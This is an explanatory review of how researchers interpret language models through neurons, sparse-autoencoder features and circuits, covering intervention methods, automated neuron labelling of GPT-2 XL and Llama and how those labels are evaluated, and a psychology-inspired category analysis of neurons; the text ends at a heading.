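# Explaining language models neuron by neuron, by feature or by circuit

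## Neurons, features and circuits: what each unit is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers choose the network's layout and training method, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction. Those numbers come with no explanation, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three steps: cut the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

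Researchers disagree about which unit to use when explaining a language model. Some use neurons, the smallest units in the model's own architecture. Others prefer features, which are patterns spread over many neurons and are usually found using a second network. To explain a whole behaviour, both groups look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that produces it.

### One token through one block

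Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. Every later part of the model adds its output to this total.

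The additions come from a stack of blocks, and each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann's illustration is "bat", whose vector may at first hold traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole update as one sum:

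r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after block i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what attention adds and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP adds. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Neurons sit inside the MLP. The MLP turns the residual stream vector into a hidden layer, usually a longer one, and each coordinate of that hidden layer is a neuron. In older models such as GPT-2 its activation on a given token is

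activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers in the residual stream (after a rescaling step), the w's are the neuron's input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a nonlinearity. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. The model multiplies the neuron's vector of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

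In an invented example, only two inputs to a neuron matter. Their weights are 2 and −1, and the neuron's bias is −1. On the token "rain" the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, so the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. On "table" the inputs are 0.5 and 1, so the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero.

Newer models mostly use a gated MLP. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families with the variant called SwiGLU. In a gated MLP each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out:

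activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is close to ReLU, except that it dips a little below zero for weakly negative inputs. Only the gate passes through Swish, so the other sum, w_in · x, keeps its sign. When the gate is open and w_in · x is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative too, and the model subtracts the neuron's output weights from the stream. A single neuron can therefore have two different effects, and some researchers treat each sign, or pole, as a separate unit. In the open model OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose negative activations raise the chance of the word "when" and whose positive activations lower it. Arora and colleagues include the sign in the name, so L23/N8079- is the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23. The choice of positive pole is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights swaps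 the poles without changing the model's behaviour.

Some studies treat a whole MLP block or attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) as a single component. A claim such as "the MLP in block 10 retrieves the capital" does not identify which of the MLP's thousands of neurons matter.

### Axes, directions and subgraphs

The coordinates of the hidden layer form a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two neurons have values 1 and −1, ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. But if we turned the axes by 45 degrees so that the same point lay on the positive half of one new axis, ReLU along the new axes would leave the point unchanged.

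Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the residual stream's coordinates have special significance in practice. In theory, the stream should have no privileged basis, because the model reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one dimension at a time.

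Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a direction, meaning a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.6 times another's might track whether a text is in French, even if neither neuron does so alone. A single neuron is also a direction under this definition, the one along its own axis. The word "feature" has since gained other meanings, so some researchers call the units that a second network finds "latents", as Sharkey and colleagues note.

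That second network is most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns a vector of the model's activations x into feature activations

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a nonlinearity, the W's and b's are the SAE's own weights and biases, and f is usually much longer than x. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from f. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild x accurately while keeping nearly all the entries of f at zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one property of the text. A transcoder differs in its target: it has to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through sparse features.

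Researchers use this extra machinery because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues' best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A leading hypothesis is that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for three features as directions 120 degrees apart. The directions overlap, but the network can still distinguish the features as long as only one is present at a time.

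A circuit is a subgraph of the model. Its nodes are units of whatever kind the researcher chooses, and its edges represent the influence of one unit on another. Olah and colleagues show a car detector whose inputs include detectors for wheels and windows. In a language model, nodes are also distinguished by token position, so Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two different tokens as two nodes.

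### What an explanation of a unit can claim

A short label such as "words for rain" can stand for three different claims about a unit. An input claim describes what activates the unit. An output claim describes what changes downstream when the unit is active. A role claim describes the unit's part in a computation, so it must include the units before and after it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for descriptions that cover causes and effects where possible. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats input and output claims as separate problems that may need separate methods, and tests only input claims.

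A researcher collects the passages on which the invented neuron is most active, finds "rain", "drizzle" and "downpour", and labels it "words for rain". The label predicts the neuron's activation on new text, so the input claim is right. But suppose that the neuron's output weights point against the direction that raises the logit of "rain". Whenever the model has just processed "rain", the neuron then makes "rain" less likely as the next token. An output claim that the neuron makes the model write about rain would therefore have the wrong sign. Perhaps the neuron's role is to stop the model from repeating a word immediately. To establish that, the researcher would have to find the other units that push towards repetition and show that this neuron cancels them.

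Some early-layer neurons in OPT, an older family of models, detect particular tokens and then suppress them, according to earlier work that Gerstner and Schütze cite. Their own study compares neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write along a direction they also detect (an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5), and more than 80% of those mostly reinforce what they detect. For the rest, what a neuron responds to is a poor guide to what it writes, though many slightly reinforce what they detect. The assumption that a neuron promotes what it responds to is safest in the early-middle layers and becomes less reliable towards the end of the network, where more neurons write against the direction they detect. These results come from weights alone, so they describe what a neuron is set up to add to the stream but not what later layers do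 with it.

Input claims can fail too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an early transformer, in which people interpreted a direction in activation space by reading the examples that activated it most strongly. The same direction seemed to have very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

To support an output claim, researchers usually interfere with the model while it runs. The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, to see what changes. If ablating the rain neuron raises the logit of "rain" by 0.6, the neuron was holding that logit down by 0.6 on that text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measures a neuron's causal effect by setting its activation to zero and comparing the model's accuracy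 and loss (its prediction error) with and without it. Zero can be an unnatural value for a unit, and the model may then behave oddly for reasons that have little to do with that unit. Using an average reduces this risk. A null result is also ambiguous, because another unit may be performing the same function. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives, and it is complete if ablating the circuit alone destroys the behaviour.

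Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, gives an example with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and stores the activation of one unit. The researcher then runs the model on the matching sentence about the Colosseum, but overwrites that unit with the stored value. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the unit carries information that distinguishes the two cases. Patching cannot detect what the cases share, because a unit that makes the model answer with some city, for example, has the same value in both runs, so swapping it has no effect.

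In steering, a researcher turns a unit up or down and observes the output. Researchers usually multiply the activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 ablates the unit, 2 doubles its effect on the residual stream, and −1 flips the activation's sign, which moves a neuron to its other pole. Multiplying has no effect on a unit whose activation is already zero, so some researchers add a fixed amount instead. Strong steering may push a unit far outside its normal range, so the effect may differ from what the unit does in ordinary text.

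All three interventions need at least one fresh run of the model for each unit or group tested, which soon adds up to a lot of computation. Attribution estimates the effects of all units from a single backward pass through the network. This pass gives the gradient of a chosen logit with respect to each unit, which is how fast the logit would change as the unit's activation changed. A unit's score is its gradient multiplied by its activation. If the rain neuron's activation is 1.5 and the gradient of the "rain" logit there is −0.4, the score is 1.5 × −0.4 = −0.6. If the neuron's activation is 0.5 on a comparison text, the researcher multiplies the gradient by the difference of 1.0 instead and gets −0.4. These scores assume the model is linear around the current input, which is sometimes a bad approximation. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient over several steps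 between the comparison value and the real one. Sharkey and colleagues also point to tests in which some gradient-based methods gave scores that did not depend on the model at all. It is sensible to use attribution to make a shortlist and an intervention to check it, as Arora and colleagues do when they rank neurons by attribution and then judge the resulting circuit by ablation in the unmodified model.

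### The dispute over units

Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no further training, and an account in terms of neurons leaves out nothing that the hidden layer does. Their disadvantage is polysemanticity, because no short label will fit a neuron that mixes several meanings.

Features may be cleaner than neurons, but they come from a second network, the SAE, which makes mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE back into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Features can also have gaps. One that seems to mean "begins with e" may fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that case. The set of features also depends on the texts used to train the SAE, which casts doubt on whether features are the model's basic units.

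*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the trade-off by scoring units on faithfulness, the share of variation in the model's internal vectors that the units reproduce, and stability, the share of units that stay distinguishable from one another when several combine. Neurons score 100% on faithfulness and 0.5% on stability, while features score 48.8% and 68.2%. The perfect score for neurons is expected, since they are part of the model's own computation. The stability measure comes from Hu and colleagues' own theory, and the unit they propose, the "atom", which is also produced by a trained SAE, scores above 99% on both measures.

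A circuit is made of smaller units, so researchers describing one still have to choose between neurons and features. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Building circuits from features avoids this problem but introduces the SAE's errors. Researchers usually handle these errors by adding an "error node" to the circuit, which holds the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct and has no interpretation of its own. Arora and colleagues conclude that, until researchers know more about what the true features are like, it is prudent to learn all they can from neurons first.

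## Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically

Researchers used to label neurons by hand, one at a time, from the passages that activated them most. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They then used GPT-4 again to estimate how good each label was.

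### Explain, simulate, score

To label a neuron, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages in which the neuron was strongly active. Each passage was a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 answered with a short description. The technology site The Decoder quotes one in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

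GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the label and some text, but no activations, to predict the neuron's activation on every token. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who later rebuilt the method, explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the simulator assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For instance, if the simulator assigns 70% to 10 and 30% to 8, the prediction is 9.4.

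The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here pᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

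Suppose a neuron has the label "vehicles", and the text is "The truck left the station". The simulator predicts activations of 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 for the five words. The real activations are 0, 9, 0, 0 and 6, because the neuron also responds to "station". The score is 60/√(80 × 72), or about 0.79, even though the label misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. OpenAI's announcement of the study treats a score of 0.8 as the level at which a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour.

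### How the labels scored

Most of the labels scored badly. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction can account for, so a label with the average score accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activation.

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons have labels that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons are not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the model's neurons. Some later accounts say that OpenAI's study interpreted 1.7% of the neurons, which would be about 5,200. That is three times as many as reached 0.8, so the 1.7% figure, which is easy to confuse with the count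 of 1,700, must use a lower threshold.

OpenAI found that the method worked less well on larger models, and suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Keller and Eisenmann describe a different method, which summarises a neuron's strongest examples as a graph of token sequences. Its accuracy fell in later layers, which supports OpenAI's suggestion. But when Choi and colleagues labelled the neurons of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score fell only from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so depth alone does not seem to determine how hard a neuron is to describe.

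The difficulty of labelling neurons in 2023 came partly from GPT-4, which wrote worse labels than people did. Its labels improved when OpenAI's researchers asked it to think of counterexamples and revise. The difficulty also came partly from the neurons, which were easier to label in models trained with a different nonlinearity.

### The same label on strong and weak activations

The score also depends on which passages are used. Huang and colleagues report that Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Such a sample includes hardly any weak or moderate activations.

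Precision and recall show what this can hide. A label's precision is the share of words fitting the label that activate the neuron. Its recall is the share of words activating the neuron that fit the label. Suppose the "vehicles" neuron activates above zero on 200 tokens of a 10,000-token text that contains 100 vehicle words. A researcher first tests the label on the 20 strongest activations and 20 random tokens. Eighteen of the 20 strongest are vehicle words, and the random tokens happen to include neither vehicle words nor activations. The researcher then tests the label on the whole text.

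| Tokens tested | Vehicle words | Tokens that activate the neuron | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest, 20 random | 18 | 20 | 18 | 100% | 90% |
| All 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 60 | 60% | 30% |

Recall falls because most of the weaker activations are on words that have nothing to do with vehicles. Precision falls because the neuron doesn't activate on 40 vehicle words, perhaps including "ferry" and "bicycle". A test built around strong activations includes such words only if they happen to be among the random tokens.

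Huang and colleagues calculate how likely random passages are to expose a wrong label. In their example, a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label predicts is wrong. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

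They then measured precision and recall for 300 real labels that had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons.

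Recall was low partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the labels were only meant to cover strong activations. This does not explain the low precision, because about a third of the words that fitted a label did not activate the neuron even weakly. The original scores also did not predict which of the 300 labels were better (their correlation with F1 was −0.1), although a correlation would be hard to detect when all the labels scored between 0.8 and 1.

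Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and failed to activate on days that did not follow "on". Another, with a label about small or minor changes, was just as active on big and major ones. In a hand check of 100 labels that had missed something, at least six neurons responded to the opposite of what their label named. More often, the words the label missed formed a coherent group with no clear link to it, as one would expect if the neuron were polysemantic.

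It can also be unclear what a label predicts. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", the wording doesn't make clear whether an activation on "mozzarella" counts for or against the label. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

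### When the dataset changes

Labels drawn from the strongest activations are also open to a problem that Sharkey and colleagues describe in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the texts used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In one dataset, these sentences suggested that the neuron detected song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles.

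The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Sentences from the same dataset sit close together in BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for a neuron may reflect the dataset more than the neuron.

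*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some studies can avoid the illusion. It examines neurons that promote one particular next token, which leaves less room for several interpretations, and it takes its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Every neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of those datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Bills and colleagues used text from GPT-2 XL's own training corpus, which is broader than a question-answering dataset, but OpenAI warns that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

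### Do the labels pick out neurons that matter?

The claims so far are input claims, about what activates a neuron. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels describe how the model uses the neuron. They used patching on tasks that GPT-2 XL solves perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". Replacing the location neurons' values with those from a sentence about France should change the answer to "Paris".

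Huang and colleagues grouped the labels into six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and set two tasks for each. For every task they patched growing shares of the neurons in three orders: by how well a matching label had scored, by how closely the neuron's activation followed the relevant words, and at random. Choosing neurons by label did about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did better than random but far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, patching the 20% of neurons that best followed the relevant words produced 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer.

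This test is demanding because success requires the model's top answer to change to the expected one. A neuron that made "Paris" only slightly more likely would not count. The labels also weren't meant to describe effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. But anyone who wants to edit a model by looking up neurons under "locations" needs the labels to match the neurons' effects, and these labels were close to useless for that purpose.

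### Transluce labels Llama

Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce applied a reworked version of the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They labelled all 458,752 of its MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of 32 layers. Because Llama has gated MLPs, they labelled each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. The two poles often respond to related things. For example, one neuron's negative pole responds to places on the US west coast, while its positive pole responds to "east coast" and "Eastern".

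Choi and colleagues made three main changes:

- They took the neurons' strongest passages from both web text and a million chatbot conversations.
- They marked the most active tokens with brackets and left out the numbers, which gave better labels.
- They generated 25 candidate labels for each pole and kept the one that scored highest.

The gain from the last change can be large. For one pole in the final layer, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The vague ones mentioned technical words or official documents, while the highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

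Simulating 25 labels per pole with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained a small simulator. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The research group EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million features in GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

To compare the automatic labels with human ones, an expert who was one of the paper's authors labelled one pole of each of 100 random neurons. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55, and the automatic label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The expert could check each label against the simulator and revise it, but wrote only about three per neuron, while the automatic method generated 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written labels. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary language model,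 the averages dropped to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones, which narrowed the gap.

That drop came from changing the simulator while keeping the labels the same, so a score depends on both the label and the simulator. The rise from 0.151 in GPT-2 XL to 0.61 in Llama therefore doesn't show a fourfold improvement in labels, because the models, texts and simulators all differ. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between words and activations that no human reader would see, and so give higher scores to labels that mean less to people.

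The Llama labels have the same bias towards strong activations as the GPT-2 XL ones, because 20 of the 25 passages used to compute each score were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. In use, some neurons labelled "bible" have activated on text with no biblical content. Choi and colleagues also noticed that neurons with high attribution, which seem to matter most for a given output, often had activations below the range that the labels describe. This is a problem for anyone who uses the labels to name the neurons in a circuit, as later work on circuit tracing does.

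### Several labels for one neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each polysemantic neuron as many labels as it seems to need. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. The system splits these into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings. It then takes one description from each group and rewrites it up to five times, using the score as feedback.

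They tried it on four layers in each of three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested. In layer 10 of Llama, for example, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.39, which was still the lowest of the four Llama layers. Layer 10 is close to where Choi and colleagues found their dip.

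These results show that feedback improves a label, but not that several labels predict a neuron better than one, because the baseline was the same system without the rewriting step and had just as many labels. Liu and colleagues compare their labels with Transluce-style single labels only through examples.

The counts of meanings should also be read with care. Liu and colleagues looked at the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than most. The system also groups GPT-4o's descriptions rather than the activations themselves, so two wordings of the same idea can count as two meanings. One Llama neuron got six labels, all about programming. Three of them involve "#" or the start of a comment, and two involve faulty or unfinished code. Another got one label for the token "Rolla", a town in Missouri, and a second for town names in general. The 2026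 re-audit of GPT-2 XL reopened a separate dispute over whether most neurons really have several meanings.

### Starting from the concept

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, reverses the procedure by starting with a concept and measuring how strongly every neuron responds to it. The concepts are parts of Python, such as the `for` loop, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons.

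For each concept, Wilam generates three sets of prompts. In set A the construct does its normal job, so `for` begins a loop. In set B the same word appears elsewhere, for example inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. The surrounding details, such as variable names and length, vary at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files. A neuron's response to the loop is then

response = average of z over A − average of z over B, where z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

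Here x is the neuron's activation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are its mean and spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. If z averages 2.5 on loops and 0.5 on the bare word, the response is 2, or twice the neuron's ordinary spread. Subtracting B removes the effect of the word "for" itself, whatever role the word plays.

Wilam draws the prompts twice to see how much the results vary by chance, and runs nine checks before he reads any result. Two of the checks can stop the process. One shuffles the A and B prompts together and the other compares two halves of the same set, so neither should produce a real response. On the 31 constructs he could test this way, the real result was typically more than ten times as large as nearly all the shuffled ones. Other checks set limits; for instance, changing the mix of surrounding code shifts the results more than twice as far as redrawing the prompts does.

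A one-word label could be misleading. Wilam compares the 5% of neurons that respond most to `for` in a loop with the 5% that respond most to `for` in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. The two sets overlap by only about a quarter, compared with 5% for two random sets and 87% for two draws of the same construct. A neuron labelled "the word for" might well belong to only one of the sets.

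Wilam also tests whether the neurons affect the model's predictions. For 16 constructs where Python's grammar fixes the next token, he sets the top 5% of neurons to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size. By the end of the main training run, the typical extra loss was 0.40 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third, and the top neurons did more damage than the random set in 14 of the 16 cases. This is much better evidence of an effect than the GPT-2 XL labels had, but it applies to sets of 7,373 neurons and is little evidence about any one of them. The method also requires someone to name the concept in advance, and Wilam has not yet repeated the work on a second model.

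### Checking a label before using it

Anyone relying on the "vehicles" label should test it at every level of activation, on text that wasn't used to write it. Precision and recall need separate tests, because examples of one kind of error will not reveal the other. The researcher has to write new sentences about ferries and bicycles to test precision, and look through the neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones to test recall. The examples should include near misses, because if the neuron also activates on "by post" and "by Tuesday", it may be responding to the word "by" in "by car". Repeating the tests on a different kind of text guards against the illusion found in BERT.

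The researcher also needs to know how well a wrong label would do. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping labels between neurons. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, ran a similar test on a model that works on medical tables. They shuffled which patients had which diagnosis and kept only the links between neurons and diagnoses that were stronger than those in the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had such a link.

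A different explainer may give the same unit a very different label. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units inside models, shows two labels for one unit of GPT-2 Small, both written with OpenAI's method. GPT-4-turbo's label was personal names or locations, while GPT-5's was mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score. Because they differ so much, it would be sensible to test both on the same text with more than one simulator.

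Human judges would avoid the simulator's quirks, but they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 to test one label with three raters and 180 inputs, and still expects an error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, testing one label for each of Llama's neurons would cost about a million dollars, so people can realistically check only a sample of a database.

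To support an output claim, such as that the neuron makes the model write about vehicles, the researcher also needs to ablate or steer the neuron. The researcher should compare the resulting change in the probability of vehicle words with the change from ablating or steering similarly active neurons in the same layer.

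## Reading a neuron as a category: the GPT-2 XL token studies

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, so most would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A neuron label such as "vehicles" doesn't show which of the words it covers are more typical. Michael Pichat and colleagues in Paris have applied the idea of typicality to language models by treating each neuron as a category whose members are tokens, some more central than others. They tested this approach on the activation data that OpenAI released with its GPT-2 XL labels.

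### Psychology applied to neurons

Pichat is a psychology lecturer who founded the consulting firm Chrysippe R&D and its AI unit, Neocognition. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) reported the group's first measurements in *Neuropsychology of AI*. All ten authors list Neocognition as an affiliation, and most also list a university or research institute.

Pichat (2024) argues in *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that a psychology of AI has to start with a model's neurons, because the model's outward behaviour, such as its cognitive and cultural biases, is only a secondary result of what happens in them. The programme therefore studies single neurons. The group calls what happens in neurons "synthetic cognition", but offers its psychological concepts as aids to interpretation and warns against anthropomorphism.

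The central concept is the category. In logic, a category has an intension, the set of properties that define it, and an extension, the set of its members. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that people rarely use strict definitions and instead judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a prototype, the most typical member. Other psychologists described ad hoc categories, which people make up for a purpose, such as things to pack for a camping trip. Pichat and colleagues think a neuron's category is ad hoc because training shapes it to help predict the next token and it need not match any human word.

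They also borrow Gérard Vergnaud's term "concept-in-action", which means a category that guides what people do even if they cannot put it into words. On this view, a neuron selects the tokens that matter for some part of the model's task, and those tokens are the extension of its concept.

Psychologists disagree about whether similarity explains how people categorise. Critics argue that any two things are alike in some respect, so similarity cannot explain categorisation until someone specifies which respects count. Defenders reply that people's similarity judgements are more stable in experiments than this suggests. Pichat and colleagues applied this question to neurons by examining whether a neuron responds similarly to similar tokens.

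### A neuron's extension

To find a neuron's extension, Pichat and colleagues average its activation on each token across the texts where the token appears. They keep the 100 tokens with the highest averages, which they call core tokens, and treat each average as that token's degree of membership. If the invented "vehicles" neuron averages 9 on "truck" and 3 on "ferry", both belong to the category, but "truck" is a more central member.

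They chose 100 tokens to look beyond the few strongest activations on which OpenAI had based its labels. But this cut-off gives every neuron 100 members, whether it responds to a dozen tokens or to thousands. Averaging also hides the effect of context, as the group acknowledges. The "days of the week" neuron that Huang and colleagues examined responded to days only after "on", and an average would hide this condition by mixing "on Monday" with "last Monday".

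All three studies cover the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, numbered 0 and 1. Each has 6,400 neurons, so the sample is about 4% of the model's neurons and comes entirely from the start of the network. The measure of similarity is the cosine between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The group mainly used GPT-2 XL's own embeddings and, in the first two studies, repeated the calculations with three separate embedding models.

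Calling this list of tokens a category would add little to a plain label unless it implied something more. In the group's account, it implies that more active tokens are better examples of the category, that the list may divide into sub-categories, and that a token's activation carries some information about which other tokens it belongs with. The three studies provide evidence on these claims.

### Tokens with nearly equal activations

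In the October 2024 study, Pichat and colleagues ranked each neuron's core tokens by activation and measured the cosine similarity between each token and the next. If tokens with close activations were also close in meaning, these similarities should be high. They averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1.

The core tokens of neuron 113 in layer 1, for example, include "whiskey", "tobacco", "caramel" and "cocoa", but also "Croatia", "Finland" and "Hungary". "Vanilla", "Denmark" and "Switzerland" all have an average activation of about 2.25. Such ties are common, involving about 47 of the 100 core tokens in a typical layer 0 neuron and 35 in a layer 1 neuron. The tied pairs had average cosine similarities of 0.375 and 0.406 in the two layers, so they were no more alike than other neighbours. The group concluded that closeness in activation and closeness in meaning are largely independent.

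Whether 0.38 is low depends on how unrelated tokens score, but the study gives no figure for random pairs. It counts any average below 0.5 as low. The same pairs averaged between 0.53 and 0.59 in the three outside embedding models, so the raw number means little on its own.

Some of the statistical tests would also have given the same result if activation were unrelated to meaning. One required the average cosine of the tied pairs to fall below the neuron's third quartile, the value that three quarters of its pairs do not exceed. Every neuron passed, but almost any random selection of pairs would too. In another test, about 5% of pairs fell in the lowest tenth of their neuron's range of cosines, and the group compared this with an assumed 1%. Since 100 tokens make 99 neighbouring pairs, the least similar pair alone accounts for that 1%, and a few others would fall near it even in a normal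 distribution.

Figures in the group's March 2025 study allow a fairer comparison. They imply that two tokens from the same quarter of a neuron's ranking have an average cosine similarity of 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1. The average for immediate neighbours is therefore only about 0.02 higher than for tokens that may be 20 places apart. This supports the October conclusion, at least for tokens to which a neuron already responds strongly. But none of the studies compares the core tokens with tokens outside the list, so they do not show whether the supposed members of a neuron's category are more alike than non-members.

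### The most active tokens

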